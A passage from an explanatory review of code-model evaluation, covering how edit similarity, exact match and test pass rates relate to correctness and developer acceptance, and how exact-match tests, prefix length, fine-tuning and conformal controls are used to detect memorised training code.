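Part of the weakness comes from text that the model only had to copy. The average fix in HumanEvalFix changes about 5% of the code, so returning the buggy code untouched would give an edit similarity of about 0.95. To measure this effect, Gruzinov and colleagues added the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of the buggy code, the original fix and the output. The fixes themselves were unchanged, but the correlation fell to about 0.40. Their own score, which removes the shared text before comparing the rest, reached a correlation of 0.64. On a second benchmark, CanItEdit, where the changes are larger, they found no significant differences between the scores.

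The shared-text problem mostly affects editing tasks. In ordinary completion, the program compares only the missing code, so the surrounding file does not inflate the score.

Agreement with test results is often better when researchers compare averages for whole models. Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and earlier on 296 blocks of code removed from ten Python repositories. They put each output into its gap, ran the project's tests, and correlated the models' average edit similarity with their pass@1. The table gives the results for four tasks, with the lowest and highest pass@1 among the models.

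| Task | Correlation | Range of pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a whole block | 0.79 | 1.3% to 53.9% |
| Complete part of a block, or add nothing | 0.99 | 0% to 78.6% |
| Complete a block with code after the cursor missing | 0.53 | 0% to 7.7% |
| Complete a whole block, with similar functions in the prompt | 0.82 | 1.0% to 55.8% |

Pan and colleagues' conclusion that edit similarity does not objectively reflect quality in most cases seems too harsh. The lowest correlation comes from the task that nearly every model failed, so there were few differences in pass@1 for edit similarity to track. It is also very imprecise because it is based on only 16 models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.8. The higher correlations, however, may overstate how well edit similarity reflects quality. Many models wrote past the end of the gap, which tends to lower edit similarity and make the tests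 fail, so some of the correlation probably reflects whether a model stopped in time.

Wu and colleagues compared pass rates with exact match and Jaccard similarity on RepoMasterEval, which has 115 Python and 173 TypeScript tasks. Ten models each made five attempts at every task. Jaccard similarity divides the number of elements two texts share by the total number of distinct elements across them. Wu and colleagues consider pass rates more dependable, partly because they are more sensitive to model size. Going from the 6.7-billion-parameter to the 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder raised pass@1 in Python from 40.9% to 44.9%, while exact match stayed at 17%.

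The paper does not report the correlation between pass@1 and exact match, but the correlation calculated from its results for the ten models is about 0.78 for Python and 0.96 for TypeScript. Exact match therefore ranks models quite well when their abilities are very different, but it is less reliable when they are close. GPT-3.5 and Codestral have almost the same pass@1 in Python, at 35.3% and 35.7%, but their exact match rates are 6% and 14%.

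Text scores work better for ranking models than for judging individual outputs because rankings average over many items. Some correct outputs score too low and some wrong ones too high, but these errors partly cancel if they affect all models alike. They do not cancel when one model consistently writes in a style closer to the developers', which may explain the difference between Codestral and GPT-3.5.

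Tests also miss errors, so even a perfect measure of correctness would sometimes disagree with them. When Wu and colleagues planted faults in the original code, the projects' existing tests caught 73.6% of them in Python and 58% in TypeScript. Adding 186 tests raised those figures to 84.5% and 68.2%. It also lowered every model's pass rate by 1.9 to 6.9 points, which means that some of the code that had passed was wrong.

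### How well the scores agree with developers

Svyatkovskiy and colleagues originally justified edit similarity as a measure of the effort a code suggestion saves a developer. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, tested this with 49 professional programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer saw 12 short Python problems, each with a correct solution and a model's attempt, and rated how useful the attempt was and how much effort it would take to fix. Excluding three participants left 552 sets of ratings.

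These programmers' ratings of how useful the code was closely tracked how little effort it took to fix, with a correlation of 0.94. Edit similarity correlated less strongly with low effort (0.48) than passing the tests did (0.62). This makes sense because code that passes usually needs no repair, even if it looks very different from the original.

Edit similarity was more informative about code that failed. The programmers rated 42% of the failing attempts as at least somewhat useful. One attempt at counting even and odd numbers, for instance, needed only a call to Python's absolute-value function. Edit similarity can help distinguish nearly correct attempts from other failures, which pass-or-fail test results can't do. A measure combining edit similarity with test results had a 14% stronger correlation with usefulness than test results alone.

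These correlations probably understate how well each score works in normal use, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which the two scores gave conflicting results. Such cases made up about 30% of the benchmark for the largest model, but the researchers aimed for two-thirds in the study. Asking how much effort it would take to reach a solution similar to the human one may also have favoured edit similarity somewhat.

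Ratings in a study differ from behaviour in an editor, which is usually measured by acceptance rate. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines this as the number of accepted completions divided by the number shown. The paper's main measure is the share of all written code that came from completions, so a long accepted suggestion counts for more than a short one.

Liu and colleagues at the telecoms company ZTE, who proposed scoring a line up to its first error, compared text scores with how often users accepted completions from the company's coding assistant. They logged 10,769 completions between 3 March and 24 April 2025. For each day with at least 100 completions, they calculated the acceptance rate and the average of each score. The daily acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.65 with exact match and 0.75 with the number of correct characters at the start of the line.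 They did not test edit similarity.

The advantage of counting from the start of the line is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The period contains at most 53 days, and the paper does not test whether the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 could be due to chance. The measure is also partly circular, because the reference text was whatever stood on the line when the developer pressed Enter. If a developer accepted a suggestion and left it unchanged, the suggestion became the reference and exact match was automatically 1.

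ByteDance has collected similar data. For *RepoSim*, Peng, Wu and colleagues recorded developers at work and turned their edits into 3,637 completion tasks. Adding the developer's recent edits to the prompt raised the exact match rate of StarCoder 2, an open model, from 17% to 27% in Python and from 21% to 33% in TypeScript. Peng and colleagues do not report whether developers would have accepted more of these completions. They say they know of no clear evidence that similarity scores or pass rates reflect acceptance, and they propose training a classifier on accepted and rejected suggestions instead.

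Wu and colleagues, also at ByteDance, report such evidence for pass rates. Over six months of use in the company's product, the rank correlation between a model's pass rate on RepoMasterEval and its acceptance rate was 0.96. Each model was in use for nearly a month, so this figure is based on only about six models. The correlation is also for test results on realistic completion tasks, not for exact match or edit similarity.

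Microsoft's results are much less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* covers 20 experiments that randomly assigned users to a new model or the existing system. Researchers compared each new model's pass@1 on filling multi-line gaps in code with the change in how many suggested characters users accepted and kept. The rank correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, and none was statistically significant. Each correlation used only 8 to 10 experiments, and most of the models had already passed some screening, so they may have been too similar to show a clear pattern.

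The Copilot experiments also show how much developers' reactions depend on things other than the code. With the model unchanged, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form reduced dismissals by 22.4% per user, an effect that no score based only on the output's text could predict.

There is limited evidence that text scores are a good guide to developers' behaviour. Edit similarity correlates moderately with rated effort in one 2022 study, and exact match correlates somewhat more strongly with daily acceptance at one company. None of these studies compares edit similarity with acceptance in real use.

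### One original among many correct answers

Most of these disagreements arise because a repository contains only one version of each piece of code, which the developer chose from many that would have worked. In the HumanEvalFix experiment by Gruzinov and colleagues, 45% of the outputs passed the tests but only 2% were identical to the original fix. On CanItEdit, the figures were 40% and 5%. Even if every exact match passed, about 96% of the passing outputs on HumanEvalFix and 87% on CanItEdit differed from the original. Comments do not explain these differences, because the researchers removed them first.

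The gap between pass rate and exact match is smaller for shorter code. In RepoMasterEval, where most of the Python targets are blocks within a function, the best model passed 44.9% of the time and matched exactly 17% of the time. The gap also depends on how much of the code is already in the prompt. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) splits 999 Python statements at random characters to imitate a developer who pauses partway through. If the prompt already contains `return self.`, for example, the model can no longer answer `return 1 + self.count`.

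More elaborate text scores do not solve the problem. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested four of them on 1,000 pairs of programs, each made up of a slow program and a faster one that does the same job. All four scores were higher for pairs that looked more similar, whereas a score that reflected only behaviour would be the same for every pair. The correlation with surface similarity was about 0.35 for the least affected score, 0.59 for another, and higher still for the other two.

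Looser definitions of a match help in some cases. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code after review, accepts an output if it contains all of the developer's changes, even if it makes others. An output that adds a required check but also removes unrelated error handling would fail exact match and pass this test. That may be too lenient, since removing error handling can do harm. The test is also still too strict in rejecting correct revisions that make fewer changes than the developer did.

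Another option is to collect several acceptable answers. In one of Copilot's internal benchmarks, each item has one or more suggestions that people have labelled good, acceptable or bad. An output that matches a suggestion receives that suggestion's score, and a language model judges any other output, using the labelled suggestions as examples. The model can give credit for answers nobody anticipated, but the result then depends on its judgement, and people still have to label the suggestions first.

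Unlike tests, text scores work on code that nobody can run. They are also faster, since comparing a few hundred short texts takes seconds. Gruzinov and colleagues cite one evaluation in which about 300 bug-fixing tasks took two days, including the time the model needed to write its answers. Another team cut the time for 500 tasks to an hour, but only with powerful hardware and specially prepared software environments.

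Text scores can also catch problems that tests miss. Tests check behaviour, so they do not normally detect a function that ignores the project's naming conventions or is much longer than it needs to be. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines models that fix a small bug but rewrite much of the surrounding code. It creates the bugs by altering working programs, so the minimal fix is known. That fix changes a single token in 50.2% of cases and at most two in 91.8%. It runs the tests first, then measures how much more the passing repairs changed than the minimal fix. Using edit distance only on code that passes avoids rewarding a wrong answer for resembling the correct one.

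Alizadeh and colleagues add that a close but incorrect completion can still save a developer from writing the code from scratch, which fits the ratings that Dibia and colleagues collected. This is a good reason to report edit similarity. But a low score is still only weak evidence that the code is bad, because correct code can differ from the developer's version.

An exact match is stronger evidence of memorisation when the code could correctly be written in many ways, because skill alone is then less likely to produce the developer's exact text. Suppose a function has 20 equally likely correct versions. A model that always solved the problem but had never seen the original would reproduce the developer's version 5% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because real models, like developers, tend to use common idioms and familiar names.

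## Exact match as the test for extracting memorised code

Extraction means getting a model to output a memorised training sequence by prompting it, and exact match is the usual test of success. Exact match is calculated the same way as in a completion benchmark, but researchers who test extraction deliberately take sequences from the training data, while benchmark designers try to exclude code that the models trained on.

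### The standard procedure

Most later studies follow a procedure that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*:

1. Take a sequence from the model's training data.
2. Split it into a prefix and a target, which is the last 50 tokens.
3. Give the model the prefix and generate 50 tokens with greedy decoding.
4. Count the sequence as extracted if those 50 tokens are identical to the target.

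The extraction rate is the share of sequences for which this works.

One example is C code from the Linux kernel. The prefix ends just inside a function called `crypto_register_template`. A model with 6 billion parameters continued with the original code, which takes a lock and then loops through `crypto_template_list`. The 2.7-billion-parameter version skipped the lock and looped through a different list, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version allocated memory for a new object. All three continuations look like kernel code, but only the first is an exact match.

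An extraction rate describes only the sample tested. Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text and code. In a sample weighted towards often-repeated passages, the 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of the sequences exactly. On sequences drawn uniformly at random, the larger 6-billion-parameter model completed only 7% exactly when given a 950-token prefix.

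Some of these matches would have happened without training on the Pile. GPT-2, an older family of models trained on other web text, completed about 6% of the weighted sample, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

### Why the target is usually 50 tokens long

A short target is easy to match by chance. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared news articles with older web text to find a length at which chance matches are unlikely. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50 tokens to be conservative.

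In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much target length matters. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 written after the model's cut-off date. With 10-token targets, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and an estimated 1.84% of the unseen ones. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% figure rests on a single match, and that text turned out to be in the training data.

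Both experiments used prose. Code contains more standard text, such as licence headers and import lists, so 50 tokens may be a less safe threshold for code. Completion benchmarks often use much shorter targets. The line `return self.count + 1` has six Python tokens, so an exact match on such a line is very weak evidence of memorisation.

### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

Greedy decoding can miss a sequence that the model would often produce under sampling, so some researchers instead measure probabilistic extraction, the chance of generating the complete target. They calculate it by multiplying the target's token probabilities.

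Suppose a file in the training data contains the line `RETRY_DELAYS = [2, 3, 7, 12]`, and the prefix ends at the opening bracket. For simplicity, each number and the punctuation after it count as one token. The table gives invented probabilities for each target token, assuming the tokens before it are correct.

| Target token | Probability | Model's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| `2,` | 0.90 | `2,` |
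| `3,` | 0.80 | `3,` |
| `7,` | 0.40 | `5,` (0.50) |
| `12]` | 0.95 | `12]` |

Greedy decoding writes `2, 3, 5,` and fails. The complete target has a probability of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.27, so a model that samples its tokens would reproduce the original in about one attempt in four. The probability of 0.95 in the last row would be hard to explain if the model had never seen the list, because nothing about 2, 3 and 7 makes 12 an obvious next number.

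Researchers can calculate this by running the model once on the complete sequence and reading off the probability of each target token, without generating any text.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found a real case with the same pattern. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token target, then produced a wrong token because the correct one was only the second most probable. Sampling from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step gave a 16.2% chance of producing the whole target.

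They then tested 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, an open model. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. If an email counts as extracted only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing across a user's attempts, sampling needs more than 17 attempts per prefix to match the greedy rate.

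Probabilistic extraction needs a minimum probability, because almost any text has some tiny chance of appearing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1%. This is stricter than it sounds, because a 50-token target reaches 0.1% only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%. The paper also extends the method to outputs that differ from the target by a few tokens.

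A sequence can be memorised and still be practically impossible to extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues calculate that a sequence with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. They propose calling a sequence extractable only if it is more probable than comparable unseen text and the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* met the first condition, but only 12.3% was also likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per prefix.

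### The true prefix or any prompt

The standard procedure requires the text that came before the target in the training data. Nasr and colleagues call a sequence discoverably memorised if the model completes it when prompted with this prefix. They call it extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that produces it. Discoverable memorisation is useful for checking what a model has stored, while extractable memorisation better reflects the risk from an outside attacker.

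Earlier studies that prompted models with true prefixes from the training data recovered around 1% of that data, whereas an early attack on GPT-2 without true prefixes verifiably recovered about 0.00001%. To find out why, Nasr and colleagues prompted open models with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia and searched the training data for any 50-token passage that also appeared in the output. They concluded that the early attack was limited mostly by how much output could be checked, and that it had probably produced far more training text than the researchers could confirm by searching the web by hand.

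The attacker must lack the training data, because otherwise a prompt could contain the sequence and ask the model to repeat it. When Cooper and colleagues tried this with a version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions, the model repeated training text and unseen text equally often.

Searching for an unusual prompt that triggers a known sequence has a similar problem. One published search method found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. When the prompt can be chosen freely enough, an exact match may reflect the prompt more than the model's memory.

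### Searching free output for training code

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, tested extraction without choosing targets in advance. They studied CodeParrot, an early open 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 5 million Python files. They gave it only the special token that marks the start of a text and generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each.

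They then used Simian, a clone-detection tool, to find passages that appeared in both the outputs and the training data. A passage had to be at least six lines long and identical, including comments and whitespace. They found 40,125 different snippets, the longest of which had 53 lines. About 57% of the outputs contained at least one.

Much of this was standard text. In a random sample of 381 snippets, 216 contained licence or copyright notices and 129 contained import statements. When Yang and colleagues prompted the model with function definitions from files outside the training data, the number of sampled snippets containing code logic (a category that includes imports) rose from 239 to 304. These prompts are closer to normal use, where a developer writes the first line of a function and asks for the rest.

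The 40,125 snippets are strong evidence that CodeParrot could reproduce long passages from its training data, but many cannot be traced to a particular file because the same text, such as a licence notice, may appear in thousands of repositories. The study also did not compare CodeParrot with a model that had not trained on this code, so it is unclear how many six-line matches would have occurred anyway.

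CodeParrot solved only 3.8% of the handwritten problems by Chen and colleagues in one attempt, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. Yang and colleagues also examined StarCoder, a larger model, but its training data was too big for their tool. They instead searched GitHub for the 100 outputs that a statistical filter rated most likely to be memorised, and found matching code for 75. This doesn't prove that StarCoder trained on the matching files, and the rate would be much lower for ordinary outputs.

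### Testing chosen pieces of code

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, applied the standard procedure to Python. They took 150-token pieces from files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and gave the first 100 tokens of each piece to Salesforce's CodeGen-2B-Mono. They then randomly selected 1,000 of the pieces that it completed exactly. In the main test, models received only the middle 50 tokens and had to produce the last 50.

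The table shows the exact-match rates for two versions of CodeGen. The Multi models were trained on text and then on several programming languages. The Mono models are the Multi models after further training on Python.

| Model size | Multi | Mono |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 2B | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| 6B | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| 16B | 29.7% | 47.1% |

The largest model completed 47.1% of a set of duplicated passages that a closely related model could already complete, so the figure does not mean that it had memorised nearly half of its training data. Using a Mono model to choose the passages may also have favoured the other Mono models.

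Al-Kaswan and colleagues did not have the training data for every model they tested, so they assumed that it included widely copied code from GitHub. This assumption is plausible but is weaker evidence than checking the data.

Dictionaries and other blocks of data were easier to extract than ordinary code. The smallest Mono model reproduced 51 of the 135 data samples (38%) but 43 of the 679 code samples (6%). For the largest Mono model, the rates were 69% and 44%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that models have to memorise such data because no general rule predicts it. That makes sense for a table of arbitrary values, but a model could continue some tables without having seen them because they follow a regular pattern.

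Newer results are lower, partly because the samples are less selective. In 2026, Meeus and colleagues tested functions of 10 to 50 lines that a language model had judged to contain meaningful logic. They did not require the functions to have duplicates. They gave OLMo-3, StarCoder and CrystalCoder up to 250 tokens of context, ending with the function's signature (its name and parameters). For 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions, these models produced a nearly word-for-word copy and versions that had not trained on the same data did not.

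### Before and after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a public model on their own code. The fine-tuned model may still reproduce its original training data, and it may also start to reproduce the new code.

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2, whose training data is public, for memorised code. They chose 1,000 pieces of Java code, each with more than three duplicates in that data. Given a 250-token prefix, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced the 50 tokens that followed 54.9% of the time. After further training, with three passes over 20,000 other Java files, the rate fell to 23.5%.

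Al-Kaswan and colleagues had found a similar decline in CodeGen. The largest version trained only on the Pile reproduced 77.9% of a set of text passages chosen because they were easy to extract. The rate fell to 35.1% after training on several programming languages and to 22.3% after further training on Python.

A model may still store old sequences after its exact-match rate falls. With 100-token prefixes, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 reproduced 39.5% of the original Java samples before fine-tuning and 1.5% after one pass over the new files. After a second pass, the rate rose to 11.0%, although Salerno and colleagues had excluded the test samples from the new files. The weights probably still stored many of these sequences after the first pass, even though greedy decoding did not reproduce them.

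The fine-tuned models also reproduced the new code, especially when it contained several copies of the same passage. The table shows exact-match rates with 100-token prefixes for the smallest and largest models, before and after fine-tuning.

| Copies in the new data | 3B before | 3B after | 15B before | 15B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
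| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The "before" columns show that not every match is extraction from the new files. Salerno and colleagues took these files from repositories whose licences excluded them from StarCoder2's training data, and removed near-duplicates of that data. The models could still complete up to 30% of the samples. Of the 120 such matches the researchers examined from the 3-billion-parameter model, 107 were licence texts, which the model had presumably seen in other files.

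Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable to extraction of fine-tuning data. Their results support this only for passages with more than three copies, where the extraction rate rose by 36.8 points for the small model and 30.9 for the large one. For passages with one, two or three copies, the large model's rate rose more.

### What raises the extraction rate

Each time a sequence appears in training, the weights are adjusted to make its tokens more probable, so a repeated sequence receives many adjustments in the same direction. For CodeParrot, Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between how often a snippet appeared in the training data and how often it appeared in the outputs. In the fine-tuning experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model's rate rose by 2.5 points for passages that appeared once and by 17.2 points for those that appeared twice.

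Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation, but it is hard to do completely. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on web text with and without repeated 50-token strings. Removing the repeats reduced the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. CodeParrot's developers removed only files that were exact duplicates, so a licence notice or helper function can remain in many files that otherwise differ.

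**Model size.** Larger models have more weights in which to store particular sequences. In the weighted sample from the Pile, a tenfold increase in model size raised the extraction rate by about 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict unseen code better, so some of an increase like this could come from better prediction rather than memorisation. Carlini and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, whose extraction rate on the Pile sequences did not show the same growth with model size.

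The two sizes of CodeParrot provide similar evidence for code. With one attempt per problem, the large model solved 3.8% of Chen and colleagues' problems and the small one 3.6%. With 10 or 100 attempts, the small model did better. Yet the large model produced 70% more memorised snippets than the small one under the same conditions (40,125 compared with 23,574), and better programming ability is unlikely to explain that difference.

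A longer prefix identifies the training passage more precisely. Carlini and colleagues raised the extraction rate of a 6-billion-parameter model from 33% to 65% by increasing the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens. Al-Kaswan and colleagues selected 1,000 samples that CodeGen-2B-Mono had completed from 100 tokens, and the model completed only 30.3% of them from 50. A longer prefix also gives a model more information from which to work out the target, so memorisation does not explain all of the increase.

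Longer outputs give a model more opportunities to produce training code. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens per output, the number of different snippets from 20,000 outputs rose from 26,420 to 61,787. Quadrupling the limit therefore produced only 2.3 times as many snippets. In the standard procedure, a longer target makes an exact match less likely, because every additional token must also match.

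### Fill-in-the-middle training

Many code models also train on fill-in-the-middle, a task that prepares them to complete code in the middle of a file. The task moves a passage from within a document to the end, so the model sees the text on both sides before predicting the passage. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) tests whether this changes what a model memorises, using passages from Project Gutenberg books, not code.

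Researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same data, one partly with fill-in-the-middle and the other only from left to right. The data contained book excerpts that each appeared between 1 and 128 times. The researchers then gave both models 100-token prefixes and calculated the probability each model assigned to the target, the next 32 tokens. The left-to-right model assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to 3,279 of about 337,000 targets, and the fill-in-the-middle model did so for 2,230.

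But the fill-in-the-middle model passed the threshold more often than the other model for excerpts that appeared 128 times. This is probably because the software cut each copy in a different place, so the model learned many overlapping parts of the passage instead of the same continuation every time, which made long exact matches rarer until there were many copies. With longer targets, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more repetitions to overtake the other.

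Text after the gap was much less useful for recall than text before it. von Arx and Dieudonné gave the fill-in-the-middle model 100 tokens of context and varied how many came from each side. When all 100 came before the gap, 85.5% of the target's tokens were among the model's 40 most probable choices, compared with 77.6% when all came after it. Replacing the text before the gap with text from another book almost eliminated exact recall, while replacing the text after it reduced recall less. Code may behave differently, because later lines often use names that the missing lines define.

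## When a high match rate is evidence of memorisation

The extraction experiments mostly began with code that was known to be, or very probably was, in the model's training data. For most benchmarks and commercial models, outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark was in the training data. If a model reproduces 30% of a benchmark's targets exactly, a researcher who suspects memorisation has little evidence besides the matches.

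The usual argument is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the model never saw the code. Matches are evidence against this hypothesis only if a similar model that did not train on the code would rarely produce them. A match rate of 30% is very strong evidence of memorisation if such a model would match 1% of the same targets, but almost no evidence if it would match 28%.

### Target length and chance matches

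Suppose a model that did not see the original in training agrees with it at each token with probability 0.95, independently. Its chance of matching a target of n tokens is 0.95ⁿ. Under greedy decoding, this probability is best read as the share of comparable targets the model would complete exactly.

Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability of memorisation, but it needs two more numbers. Suppose that a model reproduces a target it has memorised 80% of the time, and that the researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it memorised this one. After a match, the probability is

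P(memorised | match) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ)

The table also shows the result for a more sceptical researcher, who starts from 1%.

| Target length | Chance match | Probability after a match, starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.60 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 50 tokens | 0.077 | 54% | 9.5% |
| 200 tokens | 0.000035 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A 10-token match barely changes either researcher's mind, because a model that hadn't seen the code would produce one more than half the time. A 200-token match should convince both of them. At 50 tokens they still disagree, and the match alone doesn't show whose initial estimate was better.

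Several matches are stronger evidence than one. If a model matches eight out of ten 50-token targets, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 1 in 20 million under the same assumptions. But targets from one repository share names and conventions, so a model that guesses one convention correctly may match several of them, and matches on ten such targets can be much weaker evidence than matches on ten independent ones.

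### The weakness of assuming independent tokens

Multiplying token probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditioned on the preceding tokens. Using 0.95 for every token is a mistake because it ignores that context. In code, most tokens, such as closing brackets, are nearly certain given what precedes them, and most of the uncertainty comes from a few choices.

Suppose a model that has not seen a 50-token target is certain to get 45 tokens right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other five right. If the five are separate choices, it gets them all right with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.031. If they are five uses of the same new variable name, the first use determines the other four, and the probability is 0.5. In both cases the output agrees with the original at 95% of positions on average. But for the researcher who starts from a 10% probability of memorisation, an exact match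 raises it to 74% in the first case and only 15% in the second.

The true rate of agreement may also be far below 0.95. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, measured how often models predict five tokens in a row correctly. To get code that the models had probably not seen, they collected GitHub repositories from 2024 with more than 100 stars and tried to filter out any that overlapped with popular repositories from the two previous years. On the Java files, the models predicted an average of 47% of the five-token sequences correctly.

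If every token were equally difficult, the chance of matching each token would be about 0.86, and the chance of matching 50 tokens would be 0.0005 instead of 0.077. A 50-token match would then raise the probability of memorisation from 10% to over 99%, rather than to the 54% in the table.

Extrapolating from five tokens to 50 is risky, however, because some passages are much easier than others. If the five-token accuracy is 90% in half of the passages and 4% in the other half, the average is still 47%, but the model would match 50 tokens in about 17% of all passages, almost all of them in the easy half. The only safe way to find the chance rate is to measure it at the study's target length, on the same kind of code. Each model needs its own measurement, since better models predict more unseen code correctly.

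### Measuring the chance rate with unseen text

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues argue that no claim of memorisation is valid without such a comparison. They propose a procedure called a conformal test, which replaces assumptions about tokens with measurements:

1. Collect the targets to be tested, along with controls that the model cannot have trained on. Choose the controls in the same way, with the same source, format and length.
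2. Score every target and control by the same method, such as the probability that the model assigns to the complete text after its true prefix.
3. For each target, count the controls that score at least as high. With N controls, the p-value is (1 + count) / (N + 1).
4. Claim memorisation if the p-value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

If a target is unseen, it is one more item from the same pool as the N controls. Its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%. This holds regardless of how the tokens depend on one another.

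In an earlier example, a model gave the rest of the line `RETRY_DELAYS = [2, 3, 7, 12]` a probability of 0.27. If a researcher compares this with 999 similar lists from files written after the model's cut-off date, and four of those lists score 0.27 or higher, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The researcher could then claim memorisation at a false-positive rate of 1%, but not at 0.1%.

With N controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so strong claims need many controls. The false-positive rate applies to each target separately, so testing 1,000 unseen targets at 1% would produce about ten false claims of memorisation. If a paper then presents its most striking examples, some of these false claims could be among them.

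The correction can be large. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, OLMo 2 32B matched unseen 10-token targets about 24% as often as targets from its training data. About 24% of the apparent extraction could therefore be due to chance, although the comparison doesn't show which matches were.

Cooper and colleagues also scored passages by the probability of the complete target and allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting the expected false positives, they found evidence of memorisation for 2.64% of the training passages with 50-token targets but only 1.06% with 10-token targets, even though the shorter targets had ten times as many exact matches.

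Applying Bayes' theorem to the exact-match rates from the same experiment gives the probability that a passage was in the training data. If the prior probability is 10%, an exact 10-token match raises it to about 31%, and a 50-token match to at least 67%. A failure to match 50 tokens lowers it only to 9.9%, because the model also failed on more than 99% of its training passages. A low match rate is therefore very weak evidence that a model was not trained on the code.

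### Finding suitable controls

Text written after the cut-off date can contain older text. For tests on whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired each book in the training data with a recent one by the same author. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they removed passages like these before setting the threshold. New repositories similarly contain licence headers and copied helper functions. Leaving such text in the controls raises their scores, and therefore the threshold, so the test can miss memorised text.

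A mismatch between targets and controls is more dangerous, because it can cause errors in either direction. If the benchmark contains more conventional code than the controls, a model will match more of it without having memorised anything. Sometimes no closely comparable controls exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing his stories with other unseen mysteries or with English prose in general, and qualifying the conclusion to reflect the looser comparison.

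Another approach is to compare two models on the same code, as Meeus and colleagues did with two versions of Olmo-3-32B, only one of which had trained on the target functions. This avoids the problem of old and new code differing in difficulty. However, the additional training may have made the later version better at programming in general, which would also raise its match rate. Outsiders can rarely use this approach on commercial models because they lack access to suitable versions.

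### Exact matches among correct bug fixes

Researchers have applied this reasoning most directly to program repair, in which a model has to fix faulty code. The most common Java benchmark, Defects4J, dates from 2014 and now contains 854 bugs from established projects. GitBug-Java, designed to reduce the risk that models had already seen the fixes, contains 199 bugs from January to October 2023.

Kong, Cheng and Xie (2025), in *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, wrote prompts meant to make models recall their training data. For over 78% of the bugs the models corrected, the fix was identical to the developer's. This figure needs a comparison with unseen bugs to be strong evidence of memorisation, because a prompt that encourages recall may also encourage the most conventional answer.

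In a fuller study from June 2025, Kong, Xie and Liu set out the hypothesis test explicitly. Their null hypothesis is that the model has not memorised the fix. A detection method specifies an event that should be improbable under this hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the event occurs. They show that earlier detection methods fit this framework and differ in the event they use. The framework rightly requires anyone proposing a detector to explain why its event would be rare without memorisation.

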